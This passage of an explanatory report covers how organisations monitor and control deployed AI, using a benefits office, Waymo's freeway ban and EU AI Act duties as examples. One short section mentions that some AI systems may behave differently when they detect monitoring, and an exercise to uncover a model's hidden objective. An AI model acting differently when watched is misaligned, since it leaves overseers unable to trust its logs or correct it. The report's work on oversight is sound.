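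These figures assume that mistakes are independent of each other. If one large employer changes the layout of its payslips and the tool misreads all of them, mistakes arrive in batches, the count varies more, and the alarm sounds more often than the table shows. An analyst may well want to know about the payslips anyway. A week without any mistakes is also suspicious. At a true rate of 1%, this would happen by chance about once in 23,000 weeks, so it is much more likely that the re-examiners have stopped checking properly.

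### When only a small group is affected

Now suppose the error rate doubles only for widowed people, who file 5% of the claims. The overall rate becomes

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 2% = 1.05%

and the chart for all claims would sound an alarm in fewer than one week in 100. The office could go for years without noticing that the tool treats widowed people twice as badly as before.

The office therefore has to track widowed people separately. A random sample of 1,000 claims is too small for this, because only about 50 of them come from widowed people. Among those 50, the office would expect an average of half a mistake before the change and one mistake after it. A three-sigma alarm would sound at three mistakes and detect the doubling in only about one week in 13. To detect it as quickly as a doubling in the whole population, the office would have to re-examine 1,000 of the 2,500 claims that widowed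 people file each week.

No office could do this for every group. It would have to decide which groups are most at risk and sample them more heavily. These might be groups that were rare in the training records or that a wrong flag would hurt most. Smaller groups could share a chart over several months. Each additional chart also adds false alarms. Twenty charts with three-sigma limits would produce about three a year.

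A control chart detects change, so it cannot show that a group has been badly served from the start. The error rate for people with irregular hours was already 4% in the tool's first week. If the office takes that as the group's baseline, the chart will not signal a problem while the rate stays at 4%. The office also needs a fixed limit on the error rate, such as the 3% it agreed with the company for any large group.

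### When the truth arrives late or never

The control chart works because experts can settle within a week whether a flag was right, but often nobody can tell that soon. An investigation into a claimant's income may take ten weeks, so an error rate based on finished investigations reflects how the tool performed ten weeks earlier. If the rate doubled, the office would make about 5,000 extra mistakes before the first results came in. It may take years to find out whether a bank was right to grant a ten-year loan.

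Organisations never find out whether some of their decisions were correct. If the tool clears a faulty claim and nobody checks it, the office records the payment as correct. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Records from daily work are therefore systematically incomplete, since they show the right answer mainly for cases that someone decided to investigate. The random sample corrects for this in the benefits office, but to get a similar sample, a bank would have to lend to some people it expects to default.

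Rao and colleagues report that the lack of reliable correct answers is a notable barrier to monitoring. They cite research describing such answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. For a system that writes summaries or gives advice, experts may not agree on which answers are correct.

Before outcomes are known, an office can watch early signs, such as the share of claims flagged or the number of new appeals. These help it decide where to look, but they do not measure harm. When a measure is available within a day, managers can be tempted to treat it as the outcome, and after a year of doing so they may forget that it is a stand-in.

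### When acting on a prediction changes the result

Suppose the tool flags the cleaner's claim and the office stops her payments. She cannot find the payslips the office asks for, so she withdraws the claim. If the office counts withdrawn claims as faulty, it will record the mistaken flag as correct. The company may then train the next version on that record, which would make the tool more likely to flag people with irregular hours and improve its measured accuracy even as it did more harm.

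A correct alert can also look false because staff acted on it. For example, a sepsis model warns a nurse, a doctor prescribes antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. The alert is recorded as false, although it may have saved the patient's life. A hospital that judges the model by how many of its alerts were followed by sepsis would mark it down for alerts that helped prevent the illness.

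One remedy is to not act on some predictions. The office could pick one in 20 of its 300 daily flags at random and keep paying those 15 people while investigators looked into their claims. Stopped payments could not then influence what the investigators found. On the earlier figures, about 11 of the 15 claims would be faulty, so the office would pay some money it did not owe. In a hospital, ignoring warnings on purpose would usually be unethical, so researchers have to rely on less certain comparisons.

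An office that keeps paying all claimants while it checks the tool's flags avoids most of this problem. That policy, discussed earlier as a way to protect claimants, also gives the office better evidence about the tool.

Workshop participants asked Rao and colleagues how a "tighter loop between monitoring and interventions" affects drift monitoring. If the office responds to every alarm by changing the flagging threshold, the baseline no longer describes the process that produces next month's claims. The log should therefore record each intervention, so that an analyst can compare periods with the same settings.

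### Compared with what?

To find out how the tool affects people, the office has to know what would have happened without it. Suppose 6% of claimants were behind with their rent before the office introduced the tool and 8% were behind a year later. The tool may have caused the increase, but so could a rise in rents.

A comparison group helps show how much of the increase the tool caused. If arrears at a similar office without the tool rose from 6% to 7.5% over the same year, the tool accounts for perhaps half a percentage point of the two-point rise. This holds only if arrears in both places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Even with 10,000 claimants in each survey, chance alone could easily produce a difference of half a point. The director could say only that the tool probably did not cause most of the increase.

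A ministry with 20 offices could measure the tool's effect better by introducing it to the offices in a random order. Offices still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and no office would have to go without the tool permanently. The ministry would need to plan this before the first office starts, because there is no comparison group once every office uses the tool.

The obvious comparison for driverless cars is with human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, besides the 82% fewer injury crashes mentioned earlier, Waymo found 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse. An independent study in July 2026 also favoured Waymo. Its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

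Such comparisons depend on how well the two groups match. Driverless cars record every scrape, while many human drivers never report theirs, and driving on city streets at noon differs from driving on country roads at night. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, criticised the July study on the grounds that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. An average over several cities can also hide local differences, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception. These are reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution, but they seem unlikely to reverse an advantage of this size.

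### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The department called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo reported no injuries or collisions.

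The problem had occurred before. *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported a recall in June after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones. California had already imposed a restriction in May, and Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide before the recall. The company made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department's stated reason for the November ban was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite those corrections.

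Crash figures alone cannot show whether it was reasonable to restrict cars that appear to be much safer than human drivers, because a crash rate averages outcomes over all the roads and conditions in which the cars drove. Driving into closed lanes in construction zones is a pattern of behaviour in one kind of place, and it does not show up in injury statistics as long as nobody gets hurt. It still endangers the workers behind the cones, who have little protection from a car at freeway speed. Three entries without a collision are also very weak evidence of safety. By the formula used earlier for clean tests, the collision rate for such entries could still be as high as 63%.

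The best argument against the restriction is that passengers still have to travel. If they take a car with a human driver instead, and if Waymo's advantage also holds on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. It is uncertain whether the advantage holds on freeways, because the 82% figure covers all of Waymo's driving. California passengers have been able to take freeway trips only since November 2025. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that even in November 2026, the company allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas.

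The figures also mix different versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. A benefits office that updates its tool every month would have the same trouble using last year's error rate to judge the current tool. The updates may well have made Waymo's cars safer, but the record cannot show that the current version is as safe as earlier versions were on average.

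The failed correction seems to be the strongest point in the department's favour. A first incident can be bad luck, but the cars kept entering construction zones after the company had changed them to prevent it. Unlike one human driver ignoring the cones, a fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that in late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because of the closed freeway lanes and because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

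The restriction was also narrow. Waymo continued to offer more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where it probably earned most of its good record, and it could still test on freeways in other states with specialists behind the wheel. California will lift the restriction when the company shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, so regulators don't have to decide whether the cars are safe overall. A benefits office could similarly suspend the tool for people with irregular hours and keep using it for everyone else's claims.

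### Complaints and appeals

Complaints and appeals are most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to measure. Analysts cannot tell from an error rate what went wrong, but they might find out from a phone call. If the cleaner calls to point out that the form requires a yearly average, an analyst can search the log for similar cases the same afternoon. The OECD includes complaints and appeals among the sources that companies should consult about risks, along with court cases, trade unions, public incident databases and the people affected.

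Complaints are much less useful for counting problems, because the people who complain are not a random sample. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 40 people a day who read official letters easily and 40 who struggle with them. If half of the first group complains and a tenth of the second, the office receives 20 complaints from confident readers and four from the others. A manager who relied on these numbers would wrongly conclude that the errors mostly affect confident readers. And hardly anyone complains when the tool clears a faulty claim.

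Rao and colleagues report similar concerns. Workshop participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and some research cited in the paper warns that people may not report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or they do not know that they can. Many claimants will not know that software played a part in the decision. An office that wants to use complaints as a warning must tell people about the tool in the letter that stops their payment, and make it easy to reply.

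A change in the number of appeals also needs careful interpretation. If appeals fall by half, the tool may have improved, or the office may have moved the appeal form to a website that fewer people can use. The share of appeals that succeed is not the tool's error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they know they are right. Recording why appeals succeed is still useful, because thirty successful appeals about yearly averages, for example, point to one fault that the company can fix.

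### Incident reports

Complaints help the office that receives them, while incident reports are supposed to help others learn from the same failure. For example, if the tool closes a widow's claim because it has confused her with her husband, every other office that uses it needs to know.

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposed a standard form for such reports. An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to property, communities, the environment, people's health, the running of critical infrastructure or legally protected rights. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. By these definitions, Waymo's three cars in the closed lanes were probably a hazard, as was a wrong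 flag that a caseworker cancelled just before the payment stopped.

Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including a portal for product recalls and a public database of AI incidents. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps. The resulting 29 criteria fall into eight groups, which cover topics including the harm, the people affected, and the system's training data, task and autonomy. Anyone can submit a report, including a user, an affected person or an employee of the company that built the system.

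Only seven of the framework's 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. A short form suits members of the public, since a benefits claimant may not know which software the office uses. But the name and version of the system, the organisations that built or used it, and the date of the incident are all optional. Without the name and version, another benefits office cannot tell whether it has the same faulty tool. The framework allows national authorities to make more criteria mandatory, and it would be sensible to require these details at least from providers and deployers.

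The framework is meant to complement national reporting schemes, and it does not cover how to correct a fault or prevent the next one. It also depends on people submitting reports. When Perset and colleagues wrote, the OECD's *AI Incidents Monitor* collected its cases from news outlets, with open submissions planned. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about this dependence on the news. News outlets can get a good video from a driverless car passing police officers, but they may never report on a family that loses its benefits for five weeks.

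Workshop participants said that companies have little incentive to report their own failures, and described confusion over where to report different problems, such as whether a model's odd behaviour belongs with security flaws. TRENDS Research notes that mandatory reporting of AI incidents is rare outside the European Union. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that the literature on AI governance generally supports incident reporting, but that proposals differ, and sometimes conflict, in design and purpose. A scheme designed to punish negligence, for instance, will probably receive fewer honest reports than one designed only for learning from incidents.

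Even a complete database could not replace the control chart, because it would contain the number of reported failures but not the number of decisions, so nobody could calculate an error rate. Reports about benefits tools could double in a year simply because twice as many offices had bought one. Some harms also never look like incidents. Each wrong flag on a claim with irregular hours is a small administrative mistake, and the harm is visible only in the difference between 4% and 0.25%. Rao and colleagues cite the same worry, that harm spread over thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one of them.

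### What the overseers cannot see

Several of the difficulties in the NIST report concern access. The software company can examine the model but may not know how the office uses it, while the office sees the overrides and appeals but cannot look inside the model. Rao and colleagues mention an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Staff can also use AI systems that nobody monitors. If a caseworker pastes difficult claims into a chatbot on her own phone, the office's log does not record it.

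Some AI systems may behave differently when they detect that someone is monitoring them, which would make good behaviour in the logs weaker evidence that they behave well when unmonitored. This is a serious concern for advanced language models and agents, but not for a tool that only scores benefit claims.

The NIST report records the views of workshop participants and the problems that researchers have written about, and it concentrates on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It does not measure how common each problem is or test any solutions. An office that predicts one well-defined thing and has experts who can check the answer is in a much better position to monitor its system than most of the workshop participants.

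### Privacy and cost

Monitoring requires records that can expose people's private lives. A log of benefit claims, for example, contains incomes, illnesses and family troubles. Tracking groups separately to check whether the tool discriminates makes this worse, because the office may have to record people's ethnicity or disability. Removing names does not always help, because the time and details of an activity can be enough to identify a user, according to research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues. Privacy law may also prevent a company from sharing its logs with outsiders who could help find a fault.

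This objection is stronger for some systems than for others. The benefits office already holds the claims, so logging the tool's scores and the caseworkers' overrides adds fairly little. A company that monitors a therapy chatbot would have to store or read conversations that its users believed were private. Automatic summaries of many conversations may be better there, even though they leave out details that an investigator would want. Rao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between privacy and granularity.

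The office can reduce the risk by deleting entries after a fixed period and by keeping sensitive characteristics in a separate file that only a few analysts can open. It should not publish error rates for groups so small that a neighbour could guess who is in them. But if the office refused to record group membership at all, it would be unable to notice discrimination against a group, and the group would be no better protected from it.

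Cost is the more practical objection. If careful re-examination takes ten minutes per claim, 1,000 claims a week take 167 hours, or about four full-time employees. Having two people examine each claim independently would take eight. These employees process no claims and bring in no money, so their jobs are easy to cut in a year without alarms. TRENDS Research cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small companies, monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse.

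For an office with 50,000 claims a week, the expense seems justified. If the error rate doubled, the tool would make 500 extra mistakes a week, and many of them would stop someone's income. A second AI system could do some of the re-examination more cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, so people would still have to check some of its work.

A small office has a harder choice because it needs to re-examine about as many claims as a large one. An office with 1,000 claims a week would have to re-examine all of them to notice a doubling as quickly as the large office does, which would leave little reason to use the tool. Ten small offices with the same tool could each re-examine 100 claims and enter the results on one chart. They would discover a fault in the software as soon as the large office, but a problem that affected only one of them could still go unnoticed for a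 long time.

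## Authority to intervene and the division of duties between provider and deployer

Suppose the control chart at the benefits office signals a problem, and the analyst confirms that the tool now gets 2% of claims wrong. The case for continued oversight assumes that someone can act on this finding. That depends on who may change what the tool does, how fast they can change it, and who would process the claims in the meantime.

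In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that people who review automated decisions need enough information and independence to reach their own view. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. A person may have only one of these two. For example, an analyst might have a written right to pause a tool but no access to the switch, while an engineer at the company that supplies it could turn it off in a minute but is not allowed to unless the customer asks.

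### Five ways to intervene

To *override* an output is to change one decision, for example by cancelling the cleaner's flag. To *restrict* a system is to narrow what it may do or which cases it handles. The office could stop using the tool for people with irregular hours, or keep using it for everyone but no longer let a flag stop a payment. Rollback brings back an earlier version, *suspension* takes the system out of use for a time, and retirement ends its use for good. The office could divide the authority like this:

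| Intervention | Who needs authority | Possible trigger | What continues without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The caseworker | Evidence that one decision is wrong | The caseworker decides that claim |
| Restriction | The head of the claims department | A high error rate for one group | Staff assess that group's claims |
| Rollback | The duty manager, with an engineer at the company | More errors after an update | Nothing has to, because the old version takes over |
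| Suspension | The director or a deputy | Severe harm, or a fault nobody can locate | Staff assess all claims, or the office pays first and checks later |
| Retirement | The director and the ministry | A fault the company cannot fix | A replacement tool or permanent manual work |

The easier an intervention is to reverse, the more junior the staff who can be authorised to make it. Little is lost if a duty manager rolls the tool back needlessly, but suspending it needlessly may leave thousands of people waiting for money.

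Each intervention also works only against certain faults. Rollback removes a fault that an update introduced, but it would not help after a change in the savings rules, because the old version would make the same mistakes. An override helps the cleaner this month, but the tool may flag her again next month for the same reason unless somebody passes the case on.

Formal authority to override a tool can also be hard to use. In Polish job centres, some advisers had local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. An office that wants caseworkers to correct the tool should not count overrides against them.

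### Managing without the tool

The director's power to suspend the tool has little practical value if the office cannot work without it. If a caseworker needs 12 minutes to assess a claim from scratch, 10,000 claims a day would occupy 250 full-time people. An office that has shrunk to 20 caseworkers could assess only 800 a day, leaving a backlog of 9,200 after the first day. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that let senior staff go to pay for AI and realized only later that they still needed them. These companies now hire them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them.

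The office could instead pay every claim during a suspension and check later. On the earlier figures, 240 claims a day are faulty and the tool normally flags 220 of them, so in a five-day suspension the office would pay about 1,100 faulty claims it would otherwise have stopped. If the tool's wrong flags have doubled from 80 to 160 a day, about 800 people would keep an income they are entitled to. Paying first seems the better choice for a short suspension, because the office may recover some of the money later, while a family that has lost its home may not get it back. The policy becomes harder to defend after several months, especially once people learn that nobody is checking.

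The OECD names government services among activities that an organisation may find difficult to stop. It suggests a roadmap for ending the harmful activity step by step, and a public explanation of why this takes time. It also advises companies to weigh an intervention against the new risks it may create and the benefits of the system. This advice is realistic, but a government office could use a roadmap to keep a harmful tool for years. A fixed end date would make that harder. The office could also practise working without the tool, for instance by assessing one district's claims by hand for a day every few months, which would show how long the work takes.

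### Response plans and the return to service

The OECD recommends a response plan to settle these questions before the tool goes into use. The plan describes which failures would call for a correction and how staff would recognise them. It names a response team, which may need lawyers, security staff, communications staff and outside experts as well as AI developers, and states which decisions each member may take. It also sets out how much of the response is automatic, how people share authority, and whether the plan is binding.

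The hardest of these choices is probably whether to make the plan binding. When the alarm sounds, the director may have a backlog and a supplier who promises a fix by Wednesday, and she will be tempted to wait. A binding rule removes that temptation, but it also forces her to act on a false alarm or in a situation that nobody foresaw when the plan was written.

The office could set a fixed rule for decisions where a mistake would do little harm. If a weekly sample taken within a month of an update contains 20 or more mistakes, the duty manager would have to restore the old version without asking anyone. The plan could leave suspension to the director, but give her one working day to decide and require written reasons if she keeps the tool running. An automatic cut-off would be faster than either, but a missing field in the log could also trigger it.

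If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the OECD wants companies to responsibly stop developing and deploying the system until they can sufficiently manage the risks. It also wants a "high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause harm, with extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders. If the company cannot find a robust fix, it should consider alternatives such as retiring the model.

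At the benefits office, a high bar would require the company's corrected tool to handle both the claims that the faulty version got wrong and claims its engineers have not used, because the engineers may have fixed the first group and little else. In 1,000 unused claims, a tool with an error rate of 1% would usually make between 4 and 16 mistakes, and one with a rate of 2% between 11 and 29, so a result of 13 would be consistent with either rate. With 10,000 claims, the ranges are about 80 to 120 and 173 to 227, which do not overlap. The office's weekly samples would supply that many re-examined claims in ten weeks, provided the office does not give them to the company for training.

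Retiring a system also requires a plan, and the OECD advises companies to phase systems out in a way that creates no new risks. For example, if the office deletes the log along with the tool, it can no longer explain to the cleaner why it stopped her payments.

### An update that doubles the error rate

Suppose the software company installs an update, and the tool's error rate rises from 1% to 2%. The tool now wrongly flags 160 claims a day instead of 80 and wrongly clears 40 instead of 20.

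The company knows that it changed the model and which records it used for training. It may also hear from other offices with the same problem, but it does not learn which of this office's flags were wrong. The office has the claims, overrides and appeals, but if the tool runs on the company's servers, the office may not know about the update. The cleaner knows at once that her flag is wrong because she knows what she earned, but she cannot tell that dozens of other people were also wrongly flagged that day.

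It would be risky to rely on caseworkers to notice when an AI system becomes less reliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% mentioned it when the researchers asked directly.

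One group in the trial had to form its own view before seeing the system's answer, a common suggestion for reducing automation bias. In the final stage, this group did worse than the group that saw the answer first (52% versus 65%). The trial covered only one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. A change from 1% to 2% would be far harder to notice than the changes these physicians missed.

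Somebody who counts the caseworkers' objections has a better chance of noticing the problem. If the caseworkers still recognise 70% of wrong flags and object to 5% of correct ones, their objections would rise from about 67 to about 122 on the first day. If they have stopped reading the claims, the office has to wait for the weekly sample, which has about an even chance of triggering an alert each week.

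The best time to catch a faulty update is before it takes effect. If the company gives notice and supplies both versions, the office can run them side by side for a day without letting the new one decide anything. Since the tool can only clear or flag a claim, exactly one version is wrong whenever they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 140 of the day's 10,000 claims, and three people spend a day working out the right answers. The new version is wrong on 120 of these claims and the old one on 20. The office then knows, before anyone has lost a payment, that the new version makes 100 more mistakes a day. The comparison can't catch the 80 mistakes that both versions make, so the office still needs its random samples.

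The office can always ignore the flags, but if the tool runs on the company's servers, only the company can restore the old version. The fault causes 100 extra mistakes every working day, so an alarm after two weeks followed by a week of negotiation would mean 1,500. The purchase contract should therefore have given the office notice before each update, a right to refuse or reverse it, and access to the log.

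If the company will not co-operate, the office needs a way to put pressure on it. The OECD suggests that companies write their expectations into contracts, link future orders to a partner's conduct, approach regulators, and end the relationship as a last resort. It concedes that ending the relationship may be impossible when there are only a few suppliers, as with general-purpose models, which developers train for many different uses. The software company could itself depend on such a supplier. If it built the tool on another firm's model and that firm changed the model, the company may be as surprised by the change as the office.

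Once the office has found the fault, it has to send the company examples, and the company has to warn its other customers. The office also has a duty to the claimants flagged during those three weeks, because rolling the tool back won't clear their flags. It can use the version number in the log to find the roughly 5,400 flags and recheck them, which would take about 900 hours at ten minutes each.

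### What EU law requires of each side

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this exchange a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include tools that public authorities use to decide on welfare benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but it mainly changed the dates and left most of the articles on oversight as they were.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it involves | Changes in July 2026 |
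|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the lifecycle | None to the text |
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | None to the text |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | None to the text |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint capable overseers, monitor use, report risks | None to the text |
| 72 | Provider | Monitor the system after release under a written plan | Guidance replaces a compulsory template |
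| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | None to the text, but some reports go to a different authority |

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act divide oversight duties between provider and deployer. The provider, such as a software company, must build a system that someone can stop, and the deployer, such as a benefits office, must give someone the authority to stop it. Andrews explains in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that the provider must also help overseers decide when to intervene, and the deployer must give them training and support. For biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

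If the office has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to inform the company and the authorities without undue delay and to suspend use. If there is a serious incident, the office must inform the company immediately, and then the authorities. The company normally has at most 15 days to file its own report. A wrongly stopped payment may not be a serious incident, however. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An update that discriminates against one group might qualify as such a breach, but one that increases errors for everybody might not. The office has to tell claimants that it uses such a tool, but the reporting duties in these two articles do not require it to tell them that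 the tool has been failing.

The Act also requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is long enough for the investigation in this example, but the office would do well to keep the logs until the deadline for appeals has passed.

Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter IX*, which contains Articles 72 and 73, post-market monitoring means that providers collect and review experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate correction or prevention. The original EU AI Act (2024) required the European Commission to set a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The European Union wants to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable, although authorities will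 find it harder to compare plans with different formats.

The amendment also moved some supervision to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The Office now receives the serious incident reports on most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For systems built into regulated products, the Commission can limit Articles 9, 12 and 14 where other EU law protects people equally well. Deployers may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if no other data will do, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. The benefits office could use such data to compare error rates between ethnic groups, but it has no duty to do so.

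Most of these duties do not apply yet. Articles 9, 12, 14 and 26 take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU did not explicitly postpone Articles 72 and 73, which formally became applicable in August 2026. They probably have little effect yet, because both concern high-risk systems and the EU also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

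The benefits office may have even longer to comply. If a system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the office bought its tool in 2026, it may therefore have almost four years. A significant design change after December 2027 could end this grace period early, which might tempt a company to leave a flawed design unchanged.

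McClune complains that nobody explains how companies should meet the requirement for a human overseer, or who that person is. This is partly unfair, since the EU AI Act leaves the choice of person to the deployer, who knows its own staff, and the amended text requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26. But the Act sets no error rate at which the overseer must step in. Mitchell and colleagues observe that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it, although it should be a joint effort with builders and deployers. On paper, the EU's division of duties comes closer to this shared arrangement.

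South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026, so Korean companies already have duties that do not yet apply to European ones. Under Article 34, businesses that offer high-impact AI must manage its risks, protect users and arrange human supervision. Article 32 adds risk management across the lifecycle for the largest models. The OECD's comparison of frameworks places both articles under the step of tracking results, alongside the EU's separate rules on testing, incident reporting and post-market monitoring. The Korean law covers similar subjects but leaves much more of the detail to government decrees.

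### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that the provider can still reach its system. Some developers publish a model's files so that anyone can download and run them on their own computers. The developer then cannot correct or recall the copies, or observe how people use them. Licence terms can forbid harmful uses, but the OECD warns that they may be difficult to enforce for such models. It also suggests that a company could put pressure on a customer after a sale by withholding updates, support or servers, but this has little effect on someone whose copy needs none of them.

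EU law deals with this partly by moving the duties. If the benefits office downloaded a general-purpose model and turned it into a claims tool, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties that the software company had before. The original provider must help the new one by supplying documentation and technical access and disclosing known weaknesses, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system must also set out their co-operation in a written agreement. Publishers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a developer could make such agreements with thousands of people it has never heard of.

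The European Union has a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. In a recital on the ban, it accepts that the corrective measures it can reasonably expect from a provider depend on how the system was released, and it mentions open-source releases. It seems fair not to ask developers for the impossible, but this also means that the EU expects less correction after release from providers who have given up control, so the decision to publish the files matters more than any later one.

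Downloadable models have an advantage for oversight. The supplier cannot change the office's copy, so the office decides when to update, can compare versions for as long as it likes, and can always return to an earlier one. Outside researchers can examine the model without asking for access. For a deployer with competent analysts, a downloadable model may be safer than a tool that runs on someone else's server.

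If researchers discover a dangerous fault in a model that people have already downloaded, the developer can publish a warning and a better version, but people who ignore the warning will keep the old one, and some may want it because of the fault. The OECD describes release as a gradient from closed access through staged release to open download, and advises companies to consider widening deployment gradually as evidence about risks emerges. Open download requires stronger evidence than the earlier steps because nobody can undo it.

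### Who takes the blame

After the update, a newspaper finds the cleaner and asks who stopped her benefits. The log includes the name of the caseworker who approved the flag, but not the names of the engineer who changed the model or the manager who gave the caseworker 400 claims that day.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation, and many accounts stressed their error more than the panel's design.

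The argument applies well to the caseworker. She did not know about the update, had little time, and could not have stopped the tool. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, she lacked the knowledge and most of the power needed to be responsible for the rise in errors. Blaming her would also do harm, because the office would discipline one person and keep the arrangement that failed.

The usual argument for making a named person responsible for the tool is that people take more care when they must answer for the result. If nobody is named, the analyst may assume that the company is checking the update while the company assumes that the office is. Financial regulators seem to share some of this concern. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that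 monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

Making a named person answerable for an AI system makes sense as long as that person has the authority to act. A director who can suspend the tool, hire analysts and refuse an update then has a reason to do so. A caseworker lacks those powers, so making her answerable for the tool's error rate gives her reason to worry or to object to everything. She can still answer for what she controls, such as whether she read the claim. People who stop a system in good faith also need protection when the alarm turns out to be false, or they will wait too long next time.

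In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that both laws and researchers pay too much attention to the relationship between the system and its one designated human. In her view, the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. She draws on research into fields such as radiology, policing and law, which found that expertise comes from people working together and is not simply held by each person individually.

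Suppose the update makes the tool mishandle hyphenated surnames, so that ten caseworkers each see one wrong flag a day. Each takes it for bad luck. If they talk over lunch, they may discover the pattern in a day or two, well before a random sample would reveal it. Banks worries that AI will make such conversations rarer, because a score that looks certain or a fluent text gives people less reason to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did. That finding concerns chatbots and is weak evidence about a tool that only flags claims, but it would apply to caseworkers who ask a chatbot instead of a colleague about a difficult case.

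Research on expertise supports Banks's theory, but she does not test whether offices with closer relationships catch more faults. Her account could also weaken accountability if "everyone around the loop" came to mean that no specific person is responsible. The benefits office can avoid this by keeping the decision to suspend with the director while giving many more people a way to reach her. Caseworkers could meet weekly to compare odd flags, with an engineer from the company on the call. The staff who answer the phones could join them, since they are the first to hear from people like the cleaner.

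## How companies, banks and hospitals practise lifecycle oversight

The EU's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so many organisations still decide for themselves how to oversee their AI. Researchers have learned about companies' practices largely from interviews with small groups of managers. Practices at banks and hospitals are better documented, because US supervisors have published guidance on checking banks' models since 2011 and US hospitals answer a national survey about their software.

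### Oversight as a layer above control

Salgado-Criado (2025) interviewed ten executives in Spain between March and May 2023 for *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. Their companies used AI for tasks such as pricing hotel rooms and airline seats, planning shop discounts and assessing bank customers. He later also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist, who knew other kinds of automation.

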